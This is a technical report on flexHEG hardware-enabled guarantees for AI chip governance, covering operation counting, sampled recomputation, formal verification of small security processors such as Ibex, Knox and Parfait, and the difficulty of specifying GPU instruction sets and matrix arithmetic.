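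The software version runs on the server's ordinary CPU, inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose hardware signs a record of the programs loaded into it. This can provide evidence about work a developer chooses to run there, but it cannot prevent the developer from running something else outside it. It is also weak against physical attack, and researchers have extracted signing keys from such systems by tapping their memory connections.

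Nvidia is already developing some of the encryption that flexHEG needs, for commercial reasons. In April 2025, its confidential computing, which encrypts data while GPUs process it, did not yet work across several servers. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. That would help protect a model from theft, but flexHEG would still need a processor that checks compliance with the rules.

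### Counting the operations in a training run

Counting the operations behind a trained model is hard because the same data may pass through the same chip many times. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each result carried only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

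Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate count for every chip. Write Lᵢ(s) for the number of operations by chip s that could have influenced the data now on chip i. At the start, the operator turns each accelerator off and on to clear its memory, and its interlock sets its own count to zero. From then on, Lᵢ(i) rises as chip i works. Whenever chip i sends data, the interlock attaches its whole list. When data arrives from chip j, the receiving interlock updates every entry:

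Lᵢ(s) ← max(Lᵢ(s), Lⱼ(s))

The number of operations behind the data on chip i is then the sum of Lᵢ(s) over all chips s. In the example, A's final list has 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so the list for a million chips is roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

Someone might cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it again later, disguised as new training data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect the incoming data and sign its cryptographic fingerprint. Alternatively, the interlock could accept large inputs only if a dated public record of their fingerprints shows that they are several months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, reaching 10^27 operations would take more than two years.

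All of this depends on the count for the local chip, which Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock has. They suggest that it could come from the accelerator's performance counters, the kernels it receives or its power consumption. The interlock measures the messages directly, cryptography protects them in transit, and the guarantee processor calculates the maxima and sums itself. But if the accelerator's counter reports half the true number, every later total will be wrong, even if the guarantee processors add correctly. Clearing the memory also requires trust, because a hidden store that survives a power cut could carry a half-trained model into the next run.

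Could the guarantee processor do without the accelerator's counter? Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that even if the accelerator is too secret or complicated to trust, the guarantee processor can rely on its own clock. This gives an upper bound, since no chip can exceed its maximum speed. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform at most 2 × 10^15 operations per second. They need at least

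10^26 / (10^4 × 2 × 10^15) = 5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 58 days, to reach the limit. A rule based on time alone would be safe, but it would charge honest developers for every idle moment, and somebody would still have to establish the chip's true maximum speed.

### Rechecking one part in 192

The guarantee processor can also check the accelerator's results. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer's software declare each operation as it happens, for example that the accelerator has multiplied two matrices and stored the product at a certain memory address. The guarantee processor then recomputes a random part of the product and compares it with the stored values.

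They use the accelerator's structure to estimate how powerful the guarantee processor should be. By their count, an Nvidia Blackwell chip has 192 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of arithmetic units that share its work. Redoing one block's work as fast as the block does it therefore takes about 1/192, or 0.5 per cent, of the chip's computing power.

Random sampling protects well against persistent cheating. If one of the 192 blocks always returns false results and the guarantee processor checks one block at random at each step, the chance of missing the fault for t steps in a row is (191/192)^t, which is 37 per cent after 192 steps and 0.5 per cent after 1,000. But a single false result would go undetected 99.5 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore better suited to a treaty on training, where cheating has to go on for weeks, than to a guarantee that an AI system never gives a dangerous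 answer.

The guarantee processor must choose its sample after the accelerator has committed to a result, and it must read the true inputs. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify memory readings that pass through other components. Recomputation also can't reveal undeclared work. Every declared product may be correct while the accelerator uses its spare capacity for something else, so enforcing a limit on total operations still requires a bound on that capacity.

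Half a per cent of the computing power of a chip as fast as the H100 is about 10^13 operations per second, 10,000 times as many as a simple processor could perform at one instruction per cycle and one gigahertz. Petrie and Aarne think that less computing power could be workable, but a guarantee processor that rechecked arithmetic at the full 10^13 operations per second would need thousands of arithmetic units and would begin to resemble a small accelerator.

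### Which rules survive an untrusted accelerator

The interlock largely removes the need to trust the accelerator for rules about what crosses the accelerator's boundary, but most rules about what happens inside it still require that trust.

| Rule | What the interlock measures | What the guarantee processor recomputes | What remains to be trusted in the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved chips may work together | The keys and endpoints of each connection | Nothing | It has no connection that avoids the interlock |
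| No work without a current licence | The licence and the time | The signature check | It cannot do useful work once cut off |
| Model weights leave only in encrypted form | All outgoing data | Nothing | It does not hide weights in permitted output |
| No training run above 10^26 operations | Data exchanged and time elapsed | Totals, and perhaps samples of results | Its counters, or its maximum speed |
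| Every large model takes a safety test | Test questions and answers | Samples of the calculation | It ran the declared model on the unsampled questions |

A hidden backdoor in the accelerator could defeat the rule about weights. The accelerator could slightly alter harmless-looking answers so that they encoded the model's weights a few bits at a time, and the interlock would inspect every byte without finding anything to block. Cutting off an accelerator that ignores commands is more reliable. The chip might keep computing on data it already holds, but no result can get out, and the interlock can also cut its power.

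A data-centre operator can't redesign an Nvidia chip, so building a false counter into an accelerator would usually require the manufacturer's cooperation. Domestic regulators may reasonably accept that risk. It is more serious between rival states, because each may use accelerators from its own industry. A design error could also make a counter wrong.

Even a perfectly trustworthy accelerator wouldn't make every rule enforceable. An AI model that looks for security holes performs much the same calculations whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

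### What would have to be proved in the guarantee processor

The guarantee processor has no such excuse for being a black box, because everybody's confidence depends on it. For the rules above, its designers would need to establish at least that:

- the processor executes every instruction as its ISA specifies, even if a reset or interrupt arrives midway
- it accepts only firmware that has enough valid signatures and a recent enough version number
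- no digital output reveals the secret key, whether through its contents or its timing
- the encryption engine never reuses a one-time value, since with the usual method, AES-GCM, a single reuse could expose the key
- no route into the accelerator, including any debugging port, avoids the interlock
- the clock cannot run slow or restart unnoticed
- the counting program gives the right totals for every order in which messages may arrive.

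Mathematical proof can cover most of this list, but only measurement can show that the clock's crystal keeps time and that the random number generator is physically random. The core processor is the easiest part. The flexHEG reports suggest starting from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip with a small core called Ibex, which researchers have proved correct against the RISC-V specification. Verifying the interlock's data path is a larger task because the path should handle 800 gigabits per second or more. If the guarantee processor also rechecks arithmetic, its arithmetic units would need to be verified too.

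The flexHEG reports do not require any of these proofs. Petrie and colleagues say in a footnote to their 2024 report that formal verification may be useful for the processor, and elsewhere they list it alongside simulated attacks and rewards for finding bugs. The later roadmap allows 10 to 40 person-years for an open-source design and does not include a proof among its deliverables.

They rely mainly on openness, so that experts from all sides could study the published design and compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. The scans may also reveal changes made at the factory. If 1 per cent of chips have been altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one chip has been altered, which might be all a thief needs, the same sample would almost certainly miss it.

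The guarantee logic could also run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure may be easier to inspect, and a saboteur at the factory can't easily predict which part will do what. Alternatively, three guarantee processors from different makers could run the same program, with the device following the majority. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a version for two rival blocs, in which each supplies one processor and the device locks if they disagree. A backdoor in one chip could then do little more than stop the machine. But both makers would implement the same specification and could make the same mistake, and redundant designs have failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

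Publishing the design is a reasonable defence against crude backdoors but a weaker one against subtle design errors, which may go unnoticed for years. Aarne and Petrie consider the processor's logic and firmware particularly suitable for checking after the fact, much more so than the physical defences. Proving the small processor correct would therefore strengthen the part of the proposal that is easiest to prove.

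### Unhackable software and uncertain hardware

Dalrymple (2025) argued in *flexHEG*, a February talk, that engineers can use proof to build software without exploitable bugs, and cited HACMS, a US military research programme of the 2010s, as evidence. He also argued that the defender wins when both attacker and defender are as skilled as possible. A great deal of labour remains, such as adding Nvidia's drivers to the verified operating-system kernel seL4 and proving them correct, and AI may be able to do some of it.

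He was less sure about physical attacks, but still thought a defence should be possible, because an attacker has to come through a surface that sensors can cover, and signals weaken with distance and can be masked with noise. This is a plausible sketch, but it needs a complete list of the ways information can leave a chip, and engineers have no accepted method for proving such a list complete.

Dalrymple divides security into software and physical parts. This leaves out the design of the guarantee processor's circuit, and an enclosure does not fix a faulty circuit. If the circuit mishandled a reset during the quorum check, an attacker might install unauthorised firmware even if the code had no bugs and the enclosure was undamaged.

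### Dates, prototypes and money

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. By their own estimates, the integrated version could not meet that date. They estimate that adding it to all leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin work. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between 2030 and 2034. A retrofit or firmware update might take 2 to 4 years if it fits easily into existing machines.

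Progress has been slower than first planned. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) aimed for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. When the memo was written, a team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, without trying to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype could monitor power consumption. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) still called flexHEGs conceptual and recommended pursuing simpler licensing schemes in parallel. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof enclosures and memory-monitoring chips among proposed solutions. No complete flexHEG system appears to have reached a data centre by late 2026.

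Funding has also been modest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $4.1 million in grants in *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), including $1.2 million for the engineering firm Amodo Design and $461,000 for TamperSec, which works on tamper protection. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million, and no larger funding round specifically for flexHEG appears to have followed.

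American legislators have concentrated on the much simpler function of checking where a chip is. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in 2025, would require advanced AI chips to be equipped with a way of verifying their location before they are exported, and would require exporters to report chips they learn have been diverted. Location verification does much less than flexHEG, because it can show roughly where a chip is but not what the chip is computing, and it does not put a rule-enforcing processor on the data path.

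## How far small security processors have been proved correct

The designers of a guarantee processor could start with a core that has already been verified. Ibex, OpenTitan's small RISC-V core, consists of about 13,000 lines of SystemVerilog, a modern version of Verilog. Its designers built it for commercial use, not to make proofs easy, so it is a fair test of current methods. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) verified both Ibex and CHERIoT-Ibex, a more ambitious variant to which Microsoft added hardware memory protection.

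The added protection comes from replacing ordinary pointers with capabilities. A capability is a memory address bundled with limits on the region it can reach and on what a program may do there. Software can make a new capability only from an existing one, and the new one may never permit more than the old. The protection depends on the circuit enforcing this rule, which is called monotonicity.

### The same memory operations, in the same order

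A processor of this kind affects the rest of a system by reading and writing memory addresses, some of which belong to devices such as a serial port. Ploix and colleagues therefore compared the chip's memory operations with those in the official RISC-V specification, which has a formal version in the language Sail. They proved that if the chip and the specification start in the same state and receive the same inputs, they produce the same memory operations in the same order forever. Under the theorem, the chip may take any number of clock cycles for each instruction.

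Let aₙ be the specification's state before step n, and iₙ everything that arrives from outside during that step, including the instruction, any data from memory and any interrupt. The specification then gives

aₙ₊₁ = Spec(aₙ, iₙ)

The chip holds much more than this, because it has several instructions in progress at once. Let sₙ be the chip's full state at the n-th checkpoint, and let abs be the function that extracts from it the registers a programmer can see. The central claim is that

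abs(sₙ) = aₙ for every n.

The proof has four parts. In the first, the researchers attached the specification to the chip's pipeline for each type of instruction, evaluated it as the instruction left the execution stage, and checked every later change to a register against the stored result. This exposed most of the bugs, but it could miss an error between instructions, such as a register that changes when nothing should be writing to it. The second part rules out such errors by proving that each step begins in the state where the previous one ended. If the chip's state matches the specification's at step n, so that abs(sₙ) = aₙ, the first two parts together prove that it also matches at the next step, abs(sₙ₊₁) = aₙ₊₁, and the claim follows by induction.

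The third part shows that all memory requests between two checkpoints have the right addresses and data, and that none are missing. The fourth shows that the chip always reaches the next checkpoint. Without this part, a chip that froze after ten instructions would pass, because it would never reach another comparison.

Ploix and colleagues used Jasper, a commercial model checker, which is a program that searches automatically for a run that violates a stated property. Engineers often use such tools to check only a fixed number of clock cycles, but these proofs cover runs of any length because they use k-induction. This method shows that a property holds for the first k cycles and that whenever it has held for k cycles in a row, it holds in the next. However, the tool may start from a state the real chip can never reach and report a failure there. An engineer then has to work out why the state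 is impossible and prove that as a separate fact. The researchers found nearly all of these facts by hand.

Ploix estimates in *Formal Verification for Processor Cores* that the whole effort took about three years. By then, the argument joining the four parts, which the 2025 paper gave in prose, had also been checked in the proof assistant Lean. According to lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025), Peter Sewell, a computer scientist at Cambridge, took the project as evidence that full verification of such designs is viable "with reasonable effort". Three years is a long time for a core this small, but much of it went into methods and tools that the next project can reuse.

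lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains Ibex, has reproduced the proof with open-source tools. The tools check about 900 properties in under 45 minutes on a good machine, and the checks run as part of the routine tests on Ibex's code. Rivals in an agreement can therefore each repeat the check without buying the other's software or trusting its engineers. The open-source model checker, rIC3, can also output a certificate for each proof, which a separate program can verify.

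### What the Ibex proof found and what it omits

The work on CHERIoT-Ibex revealed about 30 bugs, four of which broke monotonicity. One was in the check that a memory access lies within a capability's limits. The circuit subtracted the access size from the upper limit. If the limit was 0 and the size was 4, the 32-bit result wrapped round to 2^32 − 4, so the check let through accesses far outside the permitted region.

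Another bug occurred only when a program jumped outside its permitted region, the memory was slow to respond, and an interrupt arrived before the memory responded. Random tests can easily miss this combination. The chip then saved a capability with the wrong limits, because the designers had left out a check they believed an earlier stage made unnecessary.

CHERIoT-Ibex was at an early stage of development, and Ploix and colleagues accept that ordinary testing would have found some of these bugs. Ibex itself had already been tested extensively, but the proof still revealed a case in which the processor checked its next instruction against memory-protection settings that the program had just changed. The researchers did not consider this a significant vulnerability.

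lowRISC describes the remaining caveats as relatively minor. For a guarantee processor, some of the gaps in the 2025 proof are in awkward places:

- Ploix and colleagues did not attempt conclusive proofs for multiplication and division, and programs that check digital signatures spend much of their time multiplying large numbers.
- They assumed that nobody enters debug mode, which an attacker might try to do.
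- They excluded errors on the memory bus and assumed that memory responds within ten cycles.
- They assumed, without proof, that the chip and the specification agree at the first checkpoint after a reset.

Ploix and colleagues also modified the official Sail specification, partly because it was stricter than the RISC-V standard in places. They then translated it into SystemVerilog with a prototype compiler that they tested but did not prove correct. They are confident that their version complies with the standard, but their proof shows only that the processor matches that version.

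The proof's most serious omission is timing. It carries RISC-V's security properties over to Ibex when they concern the results of instructions, but not when they concern secrecy against an attacker who can measure how long instructions take. lowRISC argues that it carries over every security property, which is too broad. Ploix and colleagues mention that a different verification method, VeriCHERI, found a weakness in CHERIoT-Ibex resembling Meltdown. Their own theorem could not have revealed this weakness, which could in principle let an attacker learn a little about any word in memory.

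A processor that only checks proofs holds no secrets, so this omission does not matter for it, and the Ibex result is already close to what it needs. A guarantee processor needs more because it holds a signing key.

### Proving that nothing leaks through the wires

A hardware security module keeps a secret key and performs a few operations with it, such as signing a certificate, without revealing the key. A guarantee processor that signs receipts would do much the same job. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) presents Knox, a framework for proving that a hardware security module works correctly and leaks nothing through its digital connections, including through timing.

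Their definition compares two situations. In the first, an attacker controls the real device's input wires and reads its output wires at every clock cycle. In the second, the attacker interacts with an emulator, a program that must imitate the device's output signals without knowing its secrets. The emulator can only call the operations in the specification, as any user could. If the attacker cannot tell the two situations apart, the real wires reveal no more than the specification allows, because the emulator produced the same signals using only those operations.

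The emulator must also run in a reasonable time. Otherwise it could take a public key, spend a billion years computing the matching secret key, and then imitate a device that leaks that key. In Knox, a person checks this requirement by reading the emulator's code.

One of the Knox devices releases a stored secret to anyone who enters the right PIN and allows at most ten wrong guesses in a row. The software added one to a counter in permanent memory after a wrong guess and reset the counter to zero after a right one. The compiler translated this so that a wrong guess took slightly longer to record. An attacker could enter a PIN and cut the power after a right guess would have reset the counter, but before a wrong guess could increase it. Repeating this would allow unlimited guesses. Athalye and colleagues point out that the code was correct and even handled power failures properly. The flaw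 was found only because no emulator could match the device's behaviour.

The largest Knox specification is for a token that generates one-time login codes. The token has 2,950 lines of Verilog and 360 lines of C and assembly. Its specification is 10 lines long, not counting the definition of the standard algorithm for the codes, and its proof is 830 lines long. The proof ran in about 50 minutes on a 2014 Intel processor, or two and a half hours when it also covered sudden power cuts. But Knox analyses the software and circuit as a single unit, which was too slow for the public-key signatures that a guarantee processor needs.

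### A signing device, from specification to circuit

Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, overcame this limit with a framework called Parfait. They proved that the Knox property can be chained from layer to layer, just as ordinary refinement can. This let them split the proof into steps between five levels: the specification, a program in a language designed for proofs, C, assembly, and the complete circuit with its software in read-only memory. Existing compilers with correctness proofs covered the middle steps.

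The main example signs certificates with elliptic-curve cryptography on an Ibex processor. A 40-line specification covers 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog. Proving that the circuit matches the assembly program is the hardest step, because one signature takes tens of millions of clock cycles. The tool runs the program and the circuit side by side on symbols that stand for all possible values. Periodically, it proves that the two agree and replaces the accumulated formulas with fresh symbols to keep the formulas from growing too large. This step takes 80 hours on one processor core.

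Each additional device took little human effort. The framework's developers report that they wrote and verified a second application, which hashes passwords, in two hours. Moving the proofs to a different RISC-V processor, PicoRV32, took them another two hours and ten lines of new proof. These times exclude the work of building the tools.

Parfait shows that Ibex runs one particular program correctly and without timing leaks, not that it runs every program correctly. This is easier to prove, but the guarantee covers only the software in the chip's read-only memory, and somebody has to rerun the analysis after any change. The eighty hours of computing this takes would be acceptable for a treaty device that receives a few updates a year. A harder problem is that the device would also need a program to receive, check and install each update, and the proof would have to cover a power failure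 halfway through the process.

Several other assumptions remain:

- An argument on paper connects the proofs made with different tools. One of the compilers, KaRaMeL, has only a partial proof, also on paper.
- The trusted base includes the proof assistants, an automatic solver called Z3, and the software that converts Verilog into a form the tool can analyse.
- The developers replaced Ibex's multiplier with a plain multiplication and left the choice of circuit to the synthesis tool. Ploix and colleagues left multiplication unproved, so neither project covers the multiplier that Ibex normally uses.
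- The guarantee excludes power consumption, radio emissions and physical attacks.

The specification also has to be deterministic, which rules out a physical source of random numbers. The signing device instead derives its one-time values from a secret key and a counter. Zhao (2024), in an MIT thesis supervised by two of the Knox researchers, extended the definition to devices with true random number generators and built a tool, Karatroc, for proving that a device meets it.

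The verified device is slow. It makes 1.1 signatures per second at 100 megahertz, while two commercial products make 12.5 and 13.7. The same software reaches 8.1 with the ordinary compiler GCC, so most of the difference comes from the verified C compiler. One signature per second is easily enough for licences that last three months, but far too slow for signing every message between two accelerators.

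### One proof for many programs

*Granite* (July 2026) removes Parfait's dependence on a single program. Lau and colleagues proved a secrecy guarantee for their processor once, covering every program whose secrets don't influence a short list of things that may affect timing, such as memory addresses and branch outcomes. A program that passes an automatic check gets this guarantee without a new analysis of the circuit. The researchers wrote the check and proved it sound in about two days. It handled a compiled encryption program, Salsa20, in under a second.

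The proof compares the real core with a "shadow" copy that has only public data. Wherever a secret could influence the timing, the shadow copy receives only the fact that the rules allow to be public, such as whether a branch was taken. If both copies always take the same number of cycles, the secrets cannot have affected the timing. While working on this proof, Lau and colleagues found that their list of public facts was incomplete. A program can choose where the processor jumps when an interrupt arrives, and that address affects what an observer sees, so it has to be on the list. Earlier work on RISC-V software missed this because it did not cover anything below the ISA.

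Their core has a four-stage pipeline, predicts branches and handles interrupts, so it is roughly comparable to Ibex. But it implements only some RISC-V instructions and keeps its program in read-only memory. The researchers synthesised it for a programmable chip but have not tested it in a complete system. Their method assumes that the whole design runs on one clock, and they do not yet know how to extend it to designs whose parts run on different clocks.

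Galois came closer to the guarantee processor's job in its SHAVE project, which built a RISC-V device that encrypts data as it passes through. Galois also built a secure start-up procedure that can report what the device has loaded. It produced an assurance case for the device, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the device is correct and secure, covering hardware, firmware and software. An assurance case may combine proofs with other kinds of evidence, so it is a weaker result than a single theorem. Still, the project shows that engineers have already treated inline encryption as a target for formal methods.

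### Writing the processor inside a proof assistant

All the work on Ibex began with a finished circuit. Designers can instead write the processor in a language that is part of a proof assistant, so that the design and the theorems about it share one set of definitions. *heRVé*, a work in progress from 2025, uses Kôika, a hardware language inside the proof assistant Rocq. A verified compiler translates Kôika designs into Verilog, so whatever the designers prove about the source also holds for the Verilog.

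The processor has two privilege levels and memory protection, and it can start Zephyr, a small operating system, and run simple test programs on it. The proofs cover only the shadow stack, a protected list of return addresses that stops an attacker from diverting a program when a function ends. The developers have not yet proved that the processor implements the RISC-V ISA, or even that its memory protection blocks forbidden accesses.

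The developers' experience with maintenance is more encouraging. An earlier version needed up to 812 lines of handwritten proof for one shadow-stack property, and those proofs broke easily when the processor changed. The new version passes each property to the solver Z3, which takes between 2 and 205 seconds. The developers then added interrupts, privilege levels and memory protection without rewriting any proofs. However, they have to trust Z3, since Rocq does not check its answers. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a guarantee processor whose design will change for years before anyone manufactures it, at least until the final version.

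### Making the trusted part smaller

Tan, Fisseha and colleagues (2023), in *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures*, avoid verifying most of the processor at all. In their design, sensitive data stays encrypted everywhere except inside one small unit. To add two numbers, this unit decrypts them, adds them and encrypts the sum with fresh random bits:

result = Enc(Dec(x) + Dec(y))

The unit runs no software and has no instructions for branching or reading memory, because either could expose a secret through the program's behaviour. When a program must choose between two values based on a secret condition, it sends both to the unit, which returns the right one in encrypted form. The rest of the processor handles only encrypted values, so it can be faulty or even hostile without revealing the secrets.

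Tan and colleagues proved by hand that no program can extract a secret if the unit's instructions meet certain conditions, then used Jasper to check whether actual circuits meet them. Of the seven versions they tested, the method accepted the correct ones and found the leaks in the flawed ones. They assumed that the random number generator and the key exchange work correctly.

This approach protects secrecy only. The untrusted part of the processor can still skip an instruction or run the wrong program, so the design could help to keep an AI model's weights secret but could not count the operations in a training run. It would also be extremely expensive for AI arithmetic. Each value occupies 16 bytes once encrypted, so one multiplication involves decrypting 32 bytes and encrypting 16. At the rate of 75 simple operations per byte that Petrie and Aarne assumed for protecting network traffic,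 that comes to

48 × 75 = 3,600

operations for a single multiplication. Dedicated circuits and reuse of decrypted values would reduce this, but hardly to a level that an AI developer would accept. The principle suits a guarantee processor's signing key better, since one small unit could hold the key and keep it from the rest of the chip.

### From a serial cable to 800 gigabits per second

| Design | Size | What the proof establishes | Lowest layer covered | Effort |
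|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex | About 13,000 lines of SystemVerilog | Same memory operations as the specification, for any program | Circuit description | About three years, including CHERIoT-Ibex; now reruns in under 45 minutes |
| Knox login token | 2,950 lines of Verilog, 360 of software | Correct results and no timing leaks, for one program | Circuit description | 830 lines of proof; about 50 minutes to run |
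| Parfait signing device on Ibex | 13,500 lines of Verilog, 2,300 of software | The same, with public-key signatures | Circuit description | About 800 lines of proof, besides the framework; 80 hours to run |
| Granite core | Four-stage pipeline, selected instructions | Correct results for any program, and no timing leaks for programs that pass a check | Source of the Verilog, before a 200-line printing step | Under a day to add branch prediction; two days for the software check |
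| heRVé | Four-stage pipeline | Shadow stack works | Verilog, through a verified compiler | 2 to 205 seconds per property |
| Encrypted-data unit | One unit inside a processor | Secrecy, for any program | Circuit description | Hand proofs, plus automatic checks of each circuit |

No entry in this table is a guarantee processor, but together the entries cover most of what its control processor would need. Ibex has the most complete instruction set, Parfait has signatures, and Granite has a secrecy guarantee that still holds when the program changes. Combining these in one core would probably take a few more years of similar work, though AI systems that write proofs may shorten that.

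In the Knox measurements, the login token communicated over a serial connection at 2 million bits per second, and the Parfait devices use the same type of connection. The interlock in a flexHEG device should handle 800 billion bits per second, 400,000 times as much. A faster processor would not close the gap. Even if a 32-bit core at 100 megahertz did nothing but read one word per cycle, it would take in only 3.2 billion bits per second. The data therefore has to flow through dedicated circuits, with the small processor only setting the rules.

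At one gigahertz, those circuits would have to encrypt 800 bits in every cycle. The standard cipher, AES, works on 128-bit blocks, so the device would need at least seven encryption engines running in parallel. The engines can be identical, so one proof could cover them all. The logic around them would be harder to prove correct, because it must put the blocks back in order and never give two messages the same one-time value, even after a reset. None of the devices in the table has such a component.

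A network interface raises the problem that Lau and colleagues left open, because data from another machine usually arrives on a different clock from the processor's. It must also handle damaged, repeated and deliberately malformed packets at full speed. The devices from Knox and Parfait finish each command before they accept another, which greatly simplifies their proofs.

Updatable firmware is the remaining gap, and probably the easiest to close. The Ibex theorem covers any sequence of instructions arriving from memory, so new firmware would not invalidate it. But nobody has yet proved, for any of these devices, that only firmware with enough valid signatures can be loaded into that memory.

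## What it would take to verify an AI accelerator

A complete proof about an accelerator, like the proof about Ibex, would show that for every program and every input, the circuit does only what its ISA permits. Ploix and colleagues could start from an official RISC-V specification that already had a formal version. Anyone attempting such a proof for an Nvidia GPU would first have to find out what its instructions do.

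### An instruction set without a manual

Programmers usually write code for Nvidia GPUs in CUDA, a dialect of C++. A compiler translates their kernels into PTX, a virtual instruction set that works across generations of GPUs. An assembler, ptxas, then turns PTX into SASS, the instructions that a particular chip executes. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia publishes a specification of PTX but not of SASS. A proof about the circuit needs the SASS specification, because the chip never executes PTX.

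Outsiders have recovered part of the specification of SASS, the machine code that Nvidia GPUs run. Nvidia offers a tool that converts SASS into readable text, but no public tool that does the reverse for recent data-centre GPUs. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F₂ Linear Algebra* (Gai, 2026) describes one that learned the encoding from 3,225 compiled files and reproduced their executable code exactly. This shows which bits stand for which instruction, but not what the instruction does to the machine.

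Some of the missing rules concern timing. *CuAsmRL* (2025) describes the control code inside each SASS instruction, including how many cycles to wait before issuing the next one. On these GPUs the compiler has to prevent an instruction from reading a result before it is ready. If an addition takes four cycles and the compiler allows only three, the next instruction reads the old value even though the chip is working correctly. A formal SASS specification would therefore have to include how long such instructions take, which the RISC-V specification leaves to the designer. Researchers think they know what another field in the control code is for, but they aren't certain.

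AMD publishes much more. For its data-centre GPUs from CDNA 1 to CDNA 4, it provides machine-readable files that list the instructions with their encodings and operands, and describe them in prose. Someone would still have to turn the prose into mathematics. Even that would leave gaps for matrix multiplication, because AMD does not document in detail how its matrix units work, according to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026).

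If the RTL is public, software can extract a specification from it. *TensorLift* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for two open accelerators, Gemmini and VTA. The tool works out how each instruction changes each register, then looks for familiar patterns such as a multiplication followed by an addition. It reduced the description of one Gemmini processing element from 686 lines to 49. It also exposed an error in a specification written by experts, who had assumed one set of settings for loading data when the hardware has three.

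But a specification extracted from a circuit also contains the circuit's mistakes. If the designers limited a result to the wrong range, the extracted specification has the same wrong range, and the proof that the circuit matches it still succeeds. Such a specification is useful to people who verify software for the chip, but it can't reveal a design error until somebody compares it with a separate account of what the chip is supposed to do.

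### What a matrix unit should answer

Matrix multiplication is the hardest instruction to specify and the one that AI uses most. Take the sum 1 + 2^−24 + 2^−24, where each term is the product of two 16-bit numbers. The exact answer is 1 + 2^−23, which fits in the usual 32-bit format. AMD's MI100 returns this answer because its matrix unit sums as many as four such products exactly and rounds once at the end, as Khattak and colleagues found. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) report in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that Nvidia's V100 aligns the terms with the largest one and keeps only 23 binary places. It therefore loses both small terms and returns 1.

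Neither chip is faulty, because neither maker promises that these units follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. The PTX documentation explicitly leaves the order of addition and the rounding unspecified.

Researchers have had to infer the rules matrix units follow by experiment. Valpey and colleagues wrote formulas for the ways a unit might work, used a solver to find inputs on which they would give different answers, and ran those inputs on real GPUs. They found that Nvidia's units cut off the low-order bits of small terms before adding, rather than rounding the exact sum towards zero as earlier tests had suggested. For 1 − 2^−25, rounding towards zero would give 1 − 2^−24, the next representable number down, but the V100 drops the small term and gives 1. Later tests described in *Hawkeye* (2026) also indicate that Nvidia's units cut off low-order bits.

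Khattak and Mikaitis built software models of the matrix units in 11 Nvidia GPUs. They compared each model with the hardware on ten million random inputs and corrected the model until the two agreed. But multiplying two lists of sixteen 8-bit numbers allows 256^32, or about 10^77, different inputs. The models are probably very good, but ten million tests can't show that they match the hardware on every input.

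Such rules are easy to get wrong. An earlier study concluded that AMD's MI100 keeps three extra bits while adding, but Khattak and colleagues found that it keeps all the extra bits. AMD's next generation, CDNA 2, dropped support for subnormals, the smallest numbers, in 16-bit inputs, so a proof about the MI100's arithmetic would not carry over to its successor.

The makers could settle the matter by publishing an exact rule for each generation. Alternatively, they could promise a maximum error ε:

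|computed − exact| ≤ ε × (|a₁b₁| + … + |aₙbₙ|)

With a suitable ε, both 1 and 1 + 2^−23 would be correct answers to the sum above, and one specification could cover several generations of chips. But two correct chips might then give different results, so an inspector could not treat every difference as a fault or a sign of cheating.

### Proofs about multipliers and adders

Once there is a specification, the arithmetic units are among the easier parts of an accelerator to verify. The usual method is equivalence checking, in which a tool proves that two circuit descriptions give the same output for every input. *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout* (2026) describes variants of a unit small enough to test exhaustively as well. A simulation ran through all 2^24 combinations of inputs, and a separate tool proved, without simulating any inputs, that the variants matched the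 original.

Simulating every possible input soon becomes impractical. The Gemmini processing element has 2^60 possible inputs, which would take 36 years to test at a billion per second. Gao and colleagues covered them all in about 25 milliseconds with the solver Z3. The proof was fairly easy because the two descriptions being compared contained the same multiplication, so the solver did not have to analyze it gate by gate. *EquivFusion* (2026) does compare a program in PyTorch, a common AI framework, with a network of gates, but its example multiplies two lists of only two 8-bit numbers each.

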